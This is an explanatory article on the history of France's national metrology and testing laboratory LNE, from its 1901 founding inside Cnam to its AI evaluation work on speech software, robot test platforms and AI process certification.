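# France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais: its history and its turn to AI evaluation

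## From a testing laboratory in 1901 to the head of French metrology in 2005

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) is France's state-owned laboratory for measurement and product testing. It answers to the minister for industry. It maintains some of the country's measurement standards, steers the laboratories that maintain the others, and sells tests, calibrations, certificates and training to about 5,000 customers, most of them companies. *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)*, by the state inspectors de Mercey and Pillet (2025), reports 589 employees at the end of 2024, or about 1,000 with the subsidiaries. Since 2008 LNE has also evaluated information-processing software, and its artificial intelligence (AI) department grew out of that work.

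Metrology is the science of measurement. Its oldest task is to keep reference standards, such as the kilogram, so that a kilogram of apples is the same amount in Lille as in Marseille. Calibration compares a working instrument with a standard. A technician might put a refrigerator thermometer next to a reference thermometer, read both at several temperatures and record how far the first one is off. Testing is done on products; a laboratory might drop a suitcase a set number of times from a set height and note what breaks. Certification is a third party's written attestation that a product or process meets stated requirements. The mark on a bicycle helmet, for example, shows that somebody other than the manufacturer has checked it. A certificate means little without sound tests, which need calibrated instruments, and calibration ultimately depends on a reference standard. LNE began mainly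 as a testing laboratory and took charge of France's reference standards only in 2005.

### A laboratory inside Cnam

The laboratory began as a department of the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam), a Paris institution for technical education that the revolutionary government founded in October 1794, six months before it adopted the metric system. Cnam made copies of the metre for the provinces, and in 1848 it took in the state's office of weights and measures. Soon afterwards two of its engineers, Arthur Morin and Henri Tresca, set up a laboratory there for testing machines. It was popular with industry but closed in 1880 for lack of money.

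The society of civil engineers wanted the laboratory back. Alexandre Millerand, a government minister, supported them, and the Paris Chamber of Commerce put up 500,000 francs. Petitgirard (2015), in *Le Cnam et la Métrologie nationale depuis les Trente Glorieuses*, dates the creation of the new laboratory to 1900. LNE's *125 years of expertise* (2026) counts from 1901, when the first director took up his post. Both dates are defensible, since the decision came in 1900 and work started in 1901. The word "national" is more misleading. The laboratory acquired it because Cnam itself became "national" in a 1900 reform, and no government had yet given the laboratory a national mission.

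There was also no agreement on what the laboratory was for. Gaston Hartmann, the artillery officer who drew up the plans, had studied the official testing laboratories of Berlin, Munich, Dresden, Vienna and Prague, and he wanted the new laboratory to run the tests industry asked for and do no research. The physicists Eleuthère Mascart and Jules Violle opposed him. Their camp believed a laboratory could not serve industry properly unless it also did scientific work on the standards behind its measurements. They prevailed at first, and Alfred Pérot, a specialist in optics, became director in 1901. But his section heads wanted paid work closer to industry, and by 1907 he had lost the post. His successor, Captain Ferdinand Cellerier, limited the laboratory to tests and inspections for almost thirty years.

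The argument resumed in 1936, when a new director, Georges-Albert Boutry, put the standards first again. He resigned in 1949. The cost of a new building in the rue Gaston-Boissier, still LNE's Paris address, had strained the budget for years, and one Cnam professor complained that Boutry had turned a testing laboratory into a research laboratory that no longer did enough tests.

### Why France had no coordinated metrology before the 1960s

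Other industrial countries had long since combined services to industry with research on standards in one national body. Germany founded its imperial physical and technical institute in 1887, Britain the National Physical Laboratory in 1900 and the United States the National Bureau of Standards in 1901.

In France, the work was scattered among several institutions. A central electricity laboratory, founded in 1882, maintained the electrical units, and the Observatoire de Paris kept the time. After 1945, the atomic energy commission (CEA) took on measurements of radioactivity. Under a 1919 decree, Cnam was formally responsible for keeping the national standards of the metric system, but its laboratory had less and less capacity for the related research.

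Retired officials say the delay arose because the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, keeper of the world's metre and kilogram, was already at Sèvres, on the edge of Paris, so ministers saw no need for a national laboratory. Petitgirard finds this too narrow. He and the historian Claudine Fontanon give more weight to the quarrel inside Cnam, where physicists and industrial engineers never agreed on a programme, whereas their British and German counterparts had done so before 1900. They also mention weaker ties between scientists and the army and the growing specialisation of French technical training, and they decline to single out one cause. Dispersal alone cannot have been the obstacle, because French metrology is still dispersed today and works. France lacked a body with the authority and money to coordinate the dispersed work.

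By the early 1960s the laboratory was in serious trouble. French law required it to check every clinical thermometer, and in 1964 it was testing nearly 13,000 a day, about 3 million a year, while the state kept 90% of the income from such checks. Its staff of 200 to 230 could not keep up with demand for industrial tests, and the director, Maurice Bellier, thought he needed 350 people. The deficit reached 585,000 francs in 1964. Research on standards had almost stopped. Jean Terrien, the head of the international bureau at Sèvres, pointed out that of 94 documents from the international committees' work between 1958 and 1963, three came from France and none from the laboratory.

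Cnam convened a working group that year, with Terrien and a director from the CEA among its members. The group found that the state paid about half of the laboratory's budget, compared with 89% for the British laboratory and 96% for the American one. It proposed dividing the laboratory into four parts with separate budgets. The state would pay in full for general metrology, while industrial testing would be funded from its own revenue. LNE's accounts still follow much the same division sixty years later.

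The armed forces' research directorate pushed for a national solution. It commissioned a survey of French measuring facilities in 1966, and two years later its officials drafted a plan for a national bureau. They submitted it in May 1968, during the student revolt and the general strike. The plan was delayed for a year, until a decree of 29 May 1969 created the Bureau national de métrologie. The Bureau was separate from the laboratory, which was by then nearly seventy years old.

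The Bureau was a light structure with no equivalent abroad. It had a steering committee, a scientific committee and a secretariat, which Cnam housed. It coordinated the existing laboratories across several ministries, helped to finance their research and linked them to industry, but did not absorb them. Cnam meanwhile set up a separate Institut national de métrologie for the scientific side, responsible for mass, length, luminous intensity and temperature. The institute gave France the research on standards that the testing laboratory had failed to sustain, but it also took researchers away from the laboratory. Petitgirard judges that the Bureau needed about 25 years to develop fully. In 1994 it became a public interest grouping, a legal form that lets several public bodies run a joint venture.

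### The Scrivener law of 1978

The testing laboratory still belonged to Cnam and accounted for roughly two thirds of Cnam's wage bill. Boutry had asked for the laboratory's independence in 1949. Cnam's board asked again in 1971, but the finance ministry refused because it doubted the laboratory could support itself.

The laboratory finally gained its independence through consumer protection. The law of 10 January 1978, named after Christiane Scrivener, the junior minister for consumer affairs, let the government ban or regulate products that endanger people in normal use and suspend the sale of a dangerous product for up to a year. The government needed somebody to examine the products if it was to use these powers, so the bill included a section on the testing laboratory. In the version that the Sénat printed during the debate, the laboratory becomes an *établissement public à caractère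 industriel et commercial* (EPIC), a state body that performs public missions and also sells services. It was to carry out studies, research, tests and inspections that help to protect and inform consumers or to improve the quality of products. *Article L823-1* of the consumer code keeps this definition almost word for word.

The change separated the laboratory from Cnam and gave it its own board and managing director. It also moved the laboratory from the education ministry's sphere to the supervision of the industry ministry. According to LNE's own account of the law, the laboratory's missions expanded to include the safety of consumer goods and a new activity, product certification.

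Certification was new both in law and for the laboratory. Article 22 of the final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi sur la protection et l'information des consommateurs de produits* (1977), defines a "certificate of qualification" as any label, mark or document that attests, for commercial purposes, that an industrial product has specific characteristics checked by a body distinct from its maker, importer or seller. Only a state-approved certifying body may issue one, under technical rules that the state has also approved, and that body may not make, import or sell industrial products. LNE fitted these conditions well, as a public laboratory that sold only its measurements. After a decree of 9 July 1980, it became one of the first approved certifying bodies in France.

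The break with Cnam had a cost. The 1964 group had wanted to bring testing and research on standards closer together, and the outcome was two institutions under two ministries, LNE under industry and the Institut national de métrologie under education. LNE had to rebuild a research capacity of its own. It did not start from nothing, since it had held the rank of a primary laboratory for reference materials since 1975, by LNE's own chronology. (Reference materials are substances of known composition against which chemists check their analyses.)

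### What the 2005 decree changed

A decree of 25 January 2005 made LNE the coordinator of French metrology. The laboratory, which had until then called itself the Laboratoire national d'essais, became the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais and kept its initials. Cnam's board had already chosen the same name in 1967 for the reformed laboratory it had in mind.

LNE, which had contributed none of those 94 documents, took over the steering of the national metrology network from the Bureau and became responsible for representing France in European and international metrology. Luc Erard, LNE's research director at the time, wrote in *Rapport d'activité 2005* that LNE had also become the largest player in metrology research.

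"Merger" would be the wrong word for this. The other laboratories in the network stayed with their own institutions, and Erard reported that all of them had been able to carry on their scientific work during the change. Their names can mislead, because each one put "LNE" in front of its own initials. LNE's *La métrologie française*, a brochure from about 2010, sets out who holds what among the four national laboratories:

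| Laboratory | Home institution | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| LNE | LNE | Electricity and magnetism, mass, dimensions, temperature, optical radiation, chemistry and biology |
| LNE-INM | Cnam | Length, mass, optical radiation, temperature |
| LNE-LNHB | CEA | Ionising radiation |
| LNE-SYRTE | Observatoire de Paris | Time, frequency, gravimetry |

Six associated laboratories cover narrower subjects. One measures gas flow, for instance, and another, at the pipeline company Trapil, measures the flow of oil products. LNE and Cnam, already partners in 1978, have come closest to a merger. They have run a joint metrology laboratory on Cnam premises in Saint-Denis since 2008. Across the network, about 225 full-time-equivalent researchers work on metrology.

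LNE steers the laboratories together with a metrology committee, which examines their proposals, sets priorities, follows the results and draws up the budgets. *French metrology network and LNE role* (Chambon, 2015) lists the committee's members as representatives of LNE, the CEA, Cnam, the Observatoire de Paris and the national research centre CNRS; outside figures from science and industry; and the ministries for research and industry. The arrangement is still in force, and ministers appointed committee members in May 2025 (Ministère de l'économie, *Arrêté du 26 mai 2025 portant nomination au comité de la métrologie*, 2025). The Bureau's method survived in substance, but the coordinator is now one of the laboratories. This gives it more technical weight than a secretariat had, and also an interest of its own in how the committee divides the money.

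### How LNE pays its way

LNE's board has 21 members, divided equally among state representatives, staff representatives and outside figures. The government appoints the chair and the managing director by decree, and sets the public missions in a contract with LNE that now runs for five years. LNE's other work is commercial, and managers of the operating departments earn bonuses based on their departments' margins.

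De Mercey and Pillet report that LNE's commercial sales came to €47.0 million in 2024 and state subsidies to about €24 million. The subsidies support the wider metrology network as well as LNE. LNE's largest contract, worth €2 million a year, is to check breathalysers for the interior ministry. Its own income makes up nearly 80% of its receipts, which is exceptional for an EPIC.

LNE's cost accounting separates its public missions from its commercial work, so that the subsidy pays only for the public missions. These cost €30.1 million in 2024 and brought in €28.8 million from subsidies, research contracts and similar sources. Profits from sales easily covered the gap, which the inspectors put at €1.2 million after rounding, as the commercial surplus reached a record €7.9 million that year. In 2023, when energy cost LNE an extra €4 million, the gap was €2.9 million. LNE raised its prices by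 8% on average that year and lost hardly any customers.

The economy ministry's annual subsidy for metrology stayed between €23 million and €24 million from 2014 to 2024, while inflation reduced its real value by nearly 20%. The ministry then cut it to €22.3 million for 2025. According to figures that LNE supplied to the inspectors, France spends about €8.5 on its national metrology laboratories for every million euros of GDP, compared with €28.9 in Britain and €41.8 in Germany. The inspectors warn that countries organise metrology too differently for an exact comparison, but accounting differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The inspectors asked the government to at least hold the subsidy steady in real terms.

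Budget pressure already affects LNE's work for the public. Its experts spent 7,585 hours on standards committees in 2024, compared with the 11,000 set in its contract with the state, and LNE has told its board that it is leaving the committees on toy safety, tobacco and fire resistance. In research, it now prefers projects that get at least half their funding from elsewhere. This favours subjects backed by state programmes, which under the government's France 2030 investment plan include quantum technology and artificial intelligence.

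## First AI work: testing speech and language software, 2008 to 2017

The state also funded LNE's first work on software. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence*, a web page from May 2018, LNE says it began research on evaluating "automatic information processing systems" in 2008. The phrase covers software that transcribes speech, translates it, reads handwriting or identifies people in television programmes, all of which LNE now counts as AI.

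Quaero, a French and German research programme on searching text, sound, images and video, started on 1 January of the same year. In *Speech Processing Technologies in Quaero*, Lamel (2012) traces the idea to 2004, before YouTube, and says the problem was that people could store everything but did not really know how to find it again. IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse that took part, puts the planned aid from the state innovation agency OSEO at €99 million on its project page, *QUAERO*, with about as much again from the partners. Thomson, an electronics company, coordinated the programme. The participants included companies, university laboratories and four public institutions: the national library, the broadcasting archive Ina, the defence procurement agency DGA, and LNE.

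LNE did much of its early work in the field for Quaero, but published accounts do not establish whether Quaero brought it into the field. The dates fit that explanation. Messina, Avrin and Ribeiro, in a chapter for the OECD, list campaigns by LNE and its American counterpart, and the earliest LNE entry in their main tables is a Quaero test of question-answering software that began in 2008. But LNE gives no cause in its own account, and neither Lamel nor IRIT explains why a laboratory known for testing consumer goods joined Quaero. LNE may already have wanted to work on software, or Quaero may have needed an evaluator and found LNE.

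IRIT describes evaluation as central to Quaero, on a scale similar to the campaigns of DARPA, the American military research agency. Another national measurement laboratory already did such work. NIST, formerly the American National Bureau of Standards, had been testing speech software since 1996 at the latest, according to the tables by Messina and colleagues.

### How an evaluation campaign works

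In an evaluation campaign, several systems do the same task on the same data, and the organisers score them by the same rules. *Speech Recognition for Machine Translation in Quaero* (Lamel, Courcinous and colleagues, 2011) describes one such campaign, Quaero's 2010 test of speech transcription, from the developers' side.

The organisers first choose a task narrow enough to score, in this case having a program write down what people said in broadcasts. They then collect recordings like those the program would process in use. The 2010 test had three hours of French and just over three and a half hours of German. Roughly 30% was news and the rest was broadcast conversation, which is harder to transcribe because people interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished.

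People then listen to the recordings and type out what they hear. These transcripts are the reference data against which the organisers will score each program. Making them is slow and expensive, which limits the size of a test. Stéphane Jourdain, the head of an LNE testing division, makes the same point about images in DirectIndustry's *France's Plans for AI Evaluation* (2024). He says a test needs at least thousands of images, but LNE can use only a limited number if an agronomist has to mark the weeds in each one.

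Before anyone runs a system, the organisers set the metric (the formula for the score) and the protocol, which defines, for example, whether a missing capital letter counts as an error. Developers get some practice material, which in 2010 was the previous year's test. The real test data must be new to the systems, since a developer who had seen the answers could tune a program to them.

The developers run their programs and hand in the output, so the evaluator does not need to see the code. A scoring tool compares the output with the reference, and people go through the errors to find out where each system fails. LNE later worked on this last step in VERA, a project funded by the national research agency ANR to locate and diagnose the errors of speech recognition systems.

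LNE did only some of this in Quaero. It organised the speech transcription tests, under the DGA's coordination, and supplied the scoring tools. A separate Quaero project collected and annotated data. The systems tested came from the French laboratory LIMSI, the German universities of Karlsruhe and Aachen, and the company Vocapia. Other partners ran their own evaluations, and researchers at IRIT each took charge of at least one task, such as music classification. Sources disagree about who organised the machine translation tests. Messina and colleagues list LNE, while Lamel and colleagues, writing at the time, credit the DGA.

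Quaero's tests began with French, German and English and added two languages a year. By 2011 the transcription test covered nine languages and 30 hours of recordings, and the four development sites submitted 91 sets of results. The programme's yearly campaigns covered more than 30 technologies, including transcription. In 2009, four partners entered 16 systems in a test of finding names and references in material including radio news, old newspapers, medical abstracts and patents.

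### Counting the wrong words

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the transcript with the reference and counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (words that nobody said).

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the reference has these 20 words: "the minister will visit the new laboratory in the rue gaston boissier on monday morning and speak to the staff". A program writes: "the minister will visit the new lavatory in rue gaston boissier on a monday morning and speak to the stuff". It makes two substitutions ("lavatory" and "stuff"), one deletion ("the" before "rue") and one insertion ("a"). Four errors in 20 words give an error rate of 20%.

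The WER can exceed 100%, because the formula divides by the number of words in the reference and a program can insert any number of extra words. If a speaker says only "yes" and the program writes "yes it is", the two insertions for one reference word give a rate of 200%. A WER of 20% therefore does not mean "80% correct", although people often read it that way.

Quaero's best French transcripts in 2010 had an error rate of 20.8%, close to that in the invented example, and its best German ones had a rate of 18.1%. Both came from combining the output of several teams' systems, which cut the error rate by about a sixth compared with the best single system. Counting capitalization errors raised one Karlsruhe system's error rate on the German test from 24.1% to 25.2%. These figures are no guide to how well speech recognition works today.

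WER gives every error the same weight. In the example, the mistake that places a minister in the lavatory counts as much as the missing "the". For someone who wants to search an archive for names, however, a wrong surname is a serious error and a missing article hardly matters. In 2016, LNE researchers and their colleagues compared WER with ATENE, a measure designed for transcripts that another program will search for names. The two measures ranked errors differently, and ATENE better predicted how well the second program would find names. A low WER therefore indicates a good transcript in general, but a buyer with a specific use in mind may need another measure.

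### From radio news to television debates

ETAPE, a campaign on French broadcasts, followed the ESTER campaigns of 2003, 2005 and 2009, according to ISLRN's *ETAPE Evaluation Package* (2017), an entry in an international register of language data. ESTER had started with radio news, in which a presenter usually reads from a script. ETAPE made the task harder by turning to television and to spontaneous speech with several people talking. The ANR paid for the campaign, and the organisers assembled 30 hours of television and radio.

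The main account of the ETAPE campaign is *The ETAPE speech processing evaluation* (Galibert, Leixa and colleagues, 2014). Its first author, Olivier Galibert, worked at LNE. Besides transcription, the campaign tested speaker diarization, which is working out who spoke when, without necessarily knowing anybody's name. It also tested named entity recognition, which is finding the names of people, places, organisations and the like, and used an unusually detailed scheme for classifying them. The annotators also marked passages where people talked over one another.

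One condition of the diarization test required software to recognise the same voice across different shows. Lamel reports that in Quaero, the diarization error for French was 16.4% when the system handled each show separately and 26.7% when it had to link speakers across shows. For English, the error rose from 11.6% to 22.5%.

Galibert and colleagues published ETAPE's results without naming the systems behind them. This suited a research campaign because laboratories could enter unfinished systems without embarrassment, but a company could not have used the results to choose a software supplier. Some participants published their own figures. A team from Le Mans reported a word error rate of 23.6% with its best single system and 22.6% by combining two. These figures cannot be compared directly with Quaero's 20.8% for French because the recordings were different.

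REPERE, which ran from 2010 to 2014, added video. Systems had to identify people in television programmes and could use the voice, the face and any name shown on screen. The DGA and the ANR funded it, and LNE ran the evaluations on French-language news, debates and entertainment programmes. A trial in early 2012 used six hours of annotated video, and yearly campaigns followed.

Messina and colleagues give rough success rates for the separate skills involved: about 97% for recognising speakers, about 85% for reading text on the screen and over 99% for recognising faces. The speaker figure also covers other campaigns, so these are not REPERE's official scores. They caution that the face figure comes from good-quality television footage, with excellent lighting and well-framed shots. Footage from a security camera in a car park lacks that lighting and framing.

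A parallel campaign, MAURDOR, tested programs on administrative documents from 2011 to 2014. The programs had to separate a page into its parts, and their success rate ranged from 60% to 90% depending on the type of object. When they also had to distinguish individual objects of the same type, the rate fell to about 40%.

Public bodies financed nearly all of this work. OSEO funded Quaero, the ANR funded ETAPE, and the ANR and the DGA funded REPERE. The ANR also funded a project on comparing voices for forensic use, which ended with an international campaign organised by LNE. LNE worked more closely with industry when it evaluated a multimedia platform for the research institute IRT SystemX and showed developers from seven companies where their systems were weak. Messina and colleagues suggest that commercial demand was slow to appear because companies usually pay to evaluate a task only once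 the technology has reached some maturity and has commercial potential. Transcription software that made one error for every five words was probably not yet mature enough for most buyers.

### Datomatic and Evalomatic

By 2017 LNE had turned some of its working methods into software. Datomatic organises data into a reference database, and Evalomatic compares a speech recognition program's transcript with those references. The two share an interface, and LNE intended to distribute them free to companies and researchers.

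They followed LNE-Visu, a 2016 tool that let the organisers of a campaign select recordings, watch or listen to them, and apply significance tests. These tests estimate whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance. If one system scores 22.6% and another 22.9% on a few hours of speech, the organisers need to know this before declaring a winner.

With such tools, a developer could score a new version of a program the day it was ready instead of waiting for the next yearly campaign. The tools could not replace a campaign, though, because a developer who runs Evalomatic on references they made themselves also chooses the recordings, and that choice can decide the result.

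### Is this metrology?

LNE (2025) says it has specialised in "AI metrology" for more than 15 years. But in May 2024, when DirectIndustry asked Jourdain whether LNE certified AI systems or only evaluated them, he answered that "we're not yet engaged in AI metrology". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "metrology" means different things in them. Jourdain was thinking of physical products, for which written standards define the test methods, and he said that AI evaluation had no equivalent standards yet. LNE's announcement used the word more loosely, to mean measuring what AI systems can do.

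LNE has a good case, at least in practice, for treating AI evaluation as a form of metrology. In *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, an article published by Techniques de l'Ingénieur, Avrin (2023) defines a benchmarking campaign as a comparison of AI systems built for the same task, at a given time and place. In the section *Evaluation campaigns*, he draws three criteria from LNE's experience: objective evaluation, repeatable measurements and reproducible experiments. Anybody who calibrates thermometers would recognise them. Repeatability is even easier to achieve with software, since Evalomatic should give the same transcript the same score every time, whereas two readings of a thermometer will differ slightly.

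LNE's neutrality also applies to its AI testing. LNE argues that a customer cannot run all the necessary tests and that a developer will be tempted to test only the cases that make the product look good. LNE sells no AI systems, so it has no product to favour. Jourdain adds that LNE treats data from a client critically and typically acquires new data for the test.

A thermometer's calibration can be traced to a national standard, but a word error rate is calculated against a transcript made by a person. This makes speech and language software difficult to test, because people mishear things and disagree about what counts as a word, a name or a good translation.

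In an experiment that Lamel describes, researchers played short clips from broadcasts to 40 native speakers of French and 76 of English. Most of the clips centred on a small word, such as "is" or "the", that a speech recognition system had got wrong. The listeners got 21.5% of the French words wrong and 22.5% of the English ones, but did much better as the clips grew longer. Annotators hear the whole recording, so their references are surely more reliable than this, but they can't remove the part of the difficulty that is in the speech itself.

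Translation is harder to score, because a sentence can have many correct translations. Messina and colleagues put the success rate of the systems in the Quaero period at about 35% when the scoring allowed only one correct translation, and at more than 70% when people judged the output.

They handle disagreement among annotators by leaving out the doubtful cases, reasoning that an example a person is unsure about cannot reasonably serve to train an AI system. Human performance on such data is then 100% by definition. This makes the score cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than real use, where people mumble and the program must still transcribe them. Messina and colleagues prefer the term "measurement science" to "metrology". They define it as identifying what a system must be able to do, choosing metrics for it, and building the test methods, data and equipment, none of which requires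 a physical standard. LNE adds that, because the value of intelligent systems lies in adapting to different situations, their evaluators must also establish the conditions in which a score holds.

That last requirement matters most because scores from different campaigns do not share a scale. Unlike kilogram measurements made years apart, word error rates from different sets of recordings cannot safely be compared. Scores can also stop being comparable within a single series of campaigns. When the organisers of a European question-answering campaign changed how they wrote questions in 2009, the scores for French and English fell sharply, probably because the questions had become harder. The remedy is to run old and new systems on the same data. Lamel did this for Quaero's 2011 and 2012 systems and found that the error rate for Italian had dropped from 17.9% to 13.5%, while the rate for Greek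 had stayed at 17.0%.

AI evaluation therefore seems closer to the product testing LNE has done since 1901 than to the metrology it took over in 2005. Neither AI nor suitcase strength has a national standard, but there is an agreed way to test a suitcase by dropping it. Jourdain expects AI to get agreed test methods too, as other products did decades ago, but in 2024 they did not yet exist.

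## How the work grew into an AI evaluation department, 2018 to 2024

On 28 March 2018, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, published a report on a national AI strategy. In it, he told the French government that test methods for AI were lacking, and he included a short passage on LNE.

### What Villani proposed and what the state did

Villani argued that developers can in theory prove an expert system safe, because it follows rules written by people, but that a system that learns has to be tested, because it bases its decisions on a model built from data. He wanted the state to develop standards, tests and measurement methods for such systems. In the French text on Vie publique, a government website, he suggested that LNE's responsibilities could grow so that it became the competent authority for evaluating AI, "au sens de la métrologie" (in the metrology sense), and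 built the necessary test methods. The official English version on AI for Humanity also uses the conditional, "could be expanded".

Two months later LNE wrote that Villani proposed to recognise it as the "competent authority in the evaluation of artificial intelligence systems". LNE had omitted the words about metrology, which limited the proposed role to working out how to test systems. Without them, the role could also include deciding which systems may go on sale, which Villani had not suggested.

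The state does not seem to have given LNE either title. LNE's legal mission, as de Mercey and Pillet quote it in 2025, still does not mention AI. The 2024 report of the government's AI commission still had a chapter on "providing France with the capacity to evaluate AI systems". DGCCRF and DGE (2025), the directorates for consumer protection and for enterprise, assigned shared technical support to the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and to PEReN, a state centre of digital expertise, in their draft list of authorities for the EU's AI Act.

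LNE received attention and project money instead. The trade publication Contrôles Essais Mesures announced the national AI coordinator, the head of the enterprise directorate and Villani as guests at LNE's first forum on AI evaluation in November 2021. The money came mostly from research programmes and a grant for test equipment.

In 2019 state inspectors took up Villani's idea. They advised LNE and its ministry to aim for European leadership in AI, if possible with the national computer science institute Inria, and to develop research and sales at the same time. LNE signed its agreement with Inria in May 2024. Six years after the inspectors gave their advice, De Mercey and Pillet found that LNE had followed it mainly in research.

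### Robots in the climatic chamber and in the field

LNE's early robot tests used equipment it already had for testing other products. For a European project called Robocom++, it put HRP-2, a humanoid robot from the LAAS laboratory, in a climatic chamber to see whether it performed as well when conditions changed. LNE could also expose a robot to salt spray, vibration or shocks.

The ROSE challenge, which was due to run from 2018 to 2022, required robots to weed *within* rows of maize, sunflowers and vegetables. LNE organised it with Irstea, a public research institute for agriculture and the environment. The ANR and the French biodiversity agency paid for it under Ecophyto II, a government plan on pesticides. A farmer can pull a hoe along the gap between rows, but weeds within a row stand right beside the crop, so a robot has to tell the two apart to remove only the weeds. A robot that can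 do this might save the farmer from spraying herbicide.

According to LNE, the organisers measured the whole chain, from detecting weeds and crop plants to the weeding itself, using both databases and real plots. Measuring each stage shows a developer what to fix. Suppose a robot leaves 30 weeds out of 100, 25 because its software overlooked them and 5 because its tool missed them. A better tool would remove at most 5 more.

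In a speech test, every transcription program can process the same recording, but once a robot has weeded a plot, the next robot needs another plot with different weeds. The database therefore gives a fairer comparison of the detection software, while the field trials show whether the machine works in mud and wind. LNE's descriptions of ROSE explain this method but give no scores for how well the robots weeded.

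Robots that move around in public also raise the problem of how much to test. Guillaume Avrin, then in charge of AI evaluation at LNE, told the magazine ActuIA in 2021 that a person passes a driving test in thirty minutes, whereas an autonomous vehicle has to cover several thousand kilometres before approval. The hard part, in his view, is deciding which conditions to vary and in what steps, which determines how large the test must be. Only a simulator can produce the scenes that end in an accident or a near miss, but it simplifies the world, so the evaluator has to trade completeness against realism. Avrin gave this trade-off as the reason for LE.IA.

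### LE.IA, platform by platform

LNE conceived the Laboratoire d'évaluation de l'intelligence artificielle, whose acronym it first spelled LEIA, in 2018. Agnès Delaborde's slide presentation *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l'IA* dates the equipment programme from 2020. LNE planned three platforms for the laboratory: one simulated, one physical and one that combined the two. LNE's current service page applies the laboratory's name to the earlier speech and language tests of the Quaero years, and so describes it as at work "since 2008".

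LE.IA Simulation has been in service since 2023. The evaluator connects the robot's algorithm to a virtual world and runs it through many versions of a scene, changing the light, the weather or the obstacles, to measure how well it decides in each one. LNE says the platform can test several million variations. Six conditions with ten settings each already give a million scenes, and testing them all physically, at one minute per scene, would take almost two years without a break. The evaluator can also repeat any scene exactly to compare two versions of a program.

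The test does not include the real robot. LNE notes that the platform does not account for the robot's control loop (the constant correction of its movements) or the time its computer needs to process data. An algorithm that brakes in time on LNE's computers might therefore brake too late on a small processor inside a delivery robot. The result also depends on how closely the virtual world resembles the real one. Delaborde lists the calibration of a simulated test bench among the open questions in AI metrology.

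LE.IA Immersion opened on 14 May 2024 at LNE's site in Trappes, west of Paris. There, LNE places a physical device in a virtual scene, such as a flat with people walking about or a street with traffic, a setup called "hardware in the loop". LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2021* describes the room as 9 metres along each side and 7 metres high, with a screen 6 metres wide and 4.2 metres tall. LNE originally planned a 360-degree projection but now puts it at 300 degrees.

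When a robot walks towards a projected pedestrian, a motion capture system records its steps and sends them to the simulator, where a digital twin of the robot makes the same movements. The simulator redraws the scene from the new position, so the pedestrian looks closer. The evaluator can measure how fast the robot reacts, how it moves and how its algorithm behaves on the robot's own computer and battery.

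Projected objects aren't solid, though, so the robot can't trip over a kerb or turn a door handle. LNE advertises endless variations of the environment, but the robot has to move through each one in real time, so a test of millions of scenes is still better run on the Simulation platform.

The third platform, LE.IA Action, is for physical tests. The plans include a climatic chamber, cameras that track the robot's movements, rough ground and mazes to cross, and handles and valves to operate. LNE took some of its models from NIST. The evaluator tests the actual robot, measuring its mobility, grip, reaction time and resistance to heat or cold. Such a test is realistic but covers only a few well-controlled situations, so a robot that crosses LNE's maze may still fail in a crowded station.

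Action was probably not open by the end of 2025. De Mercey and Pillet wrote in September 2025 that LNE envisaged a launch "in the coming years", and the AI pages of LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025* mention the opening of Immersion but not of Action. However, LNE's service page describes Action in the present tense, as if it were already available.

Besides tests on the three platforms, Delaborde describes a fourth kind, which uses databases and continues the older work on speech and images. These tests allow the most detailed statistical analysis, but only of situations already recorded. Avrin explained to ActuIA how LNE might get data that the developer has not used. For common things such as road signs, an independent body can build its own reference database. For a very rare disease, the developer may hold the only data, so the evaluator has to ask for cases that the developer kept out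 of training and then alter them, for example by adding noise.

### Who paid for Immersion

De Mercey and Pillet put the funding of Immersion at €1.5 million, but the contributions they list add up to €1.669 million:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| European Union, through its testing facilities | €750,000 |
| France Relance, the state recovery plan: paid by the public investment bank Bpifrance | €390,000 |
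| France Relance: paid by LNE itself | €347,000 |
| Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, the local authority | €100,000 |
| PRISSMA, a research project on autonomous vehicles | €82,000 |

The inspectors do not explain the difference. On either total, LNE paid less than a quarter.

The project also grew larger and took longer than LNE had planned. In its 2021 report, LNE expected to finish the room in 2022 and said the €390,000 grant would cover nearly half of the investment, which implies a total of about €800,000. The final total was about twice that, and the European money accounts for most of the increase.

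PRISSMA brought together about twenty partners, including the car parts supplier Valeo and the Paris transport operator RATP, to work out how the state could approve AI in autonomous vehicles. LNE led three of its eight work packages. One of them covered how much of an approval test could take place in simulation and how to certify that the simulation was good enough. The partners planned to test the procedure in 2024 on driverless shuttles and delivery robots.

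The EU contributed through the Testing and Experimentation Facilities, three projects in which companies can test AI products for health care, cities, and farming and food. LNE takes part in all three, coordinates the French partners and offers LE.IA as one of the test sites. Companies apply through a single portal. Small and medium-sized firms based in Europe may get a discount on LNE's price, and the EU programme pays for the discount. The tests are also meant to prepare these firms for the AI Act.

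EU money has helped build the platform and also lowers the price of using it. This is reasonable for a new service whose customers are often start-ups, but it means many bookings at Immersion would not show that companies are willing to pay the full price.

### Certifying how a company works

LNE's second AI service, certifying AI processes, needs no robot or test data. In 2020, LNE set up a working group to write the certification standard. Avrin named Michelin, Orange, Thales and the consultancy Axionable among the members. ActuIA reported that LNE put a trial version online for comment until 21 May 2021 and planned the first official version for the end of June.

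LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* describes what the auditors examine. The standard applies to software that uses machine learning, in any industry, and covers four processes:

- design, in which the developer turns a customer's needs into a specification;
- development, including the training of the model and the quality of the data;
- evaluation, in which the developer checks the system against the specification before release;
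- maintenance, which has to keep the system within the specification once it is in use.

A certificate lasts three years, with follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months.

The standard sets no requirements for the AI function itself. If the maker of a weeding robot applied, an auditor might ask whether the company had kept its test images separate from its training images and had chosen its metric before the test, but would not measure how well the robot weeds. A company with careful methods can still build a poor robot, and the certificate would not show this. A test like those in ROSE would, but its result applies to one version of one machine, and the maker may change the software a month later. A process certificate remains valid after such a change. It also lets LNE use one standard for both banks and road builders, whereas no single performance test could cover both.

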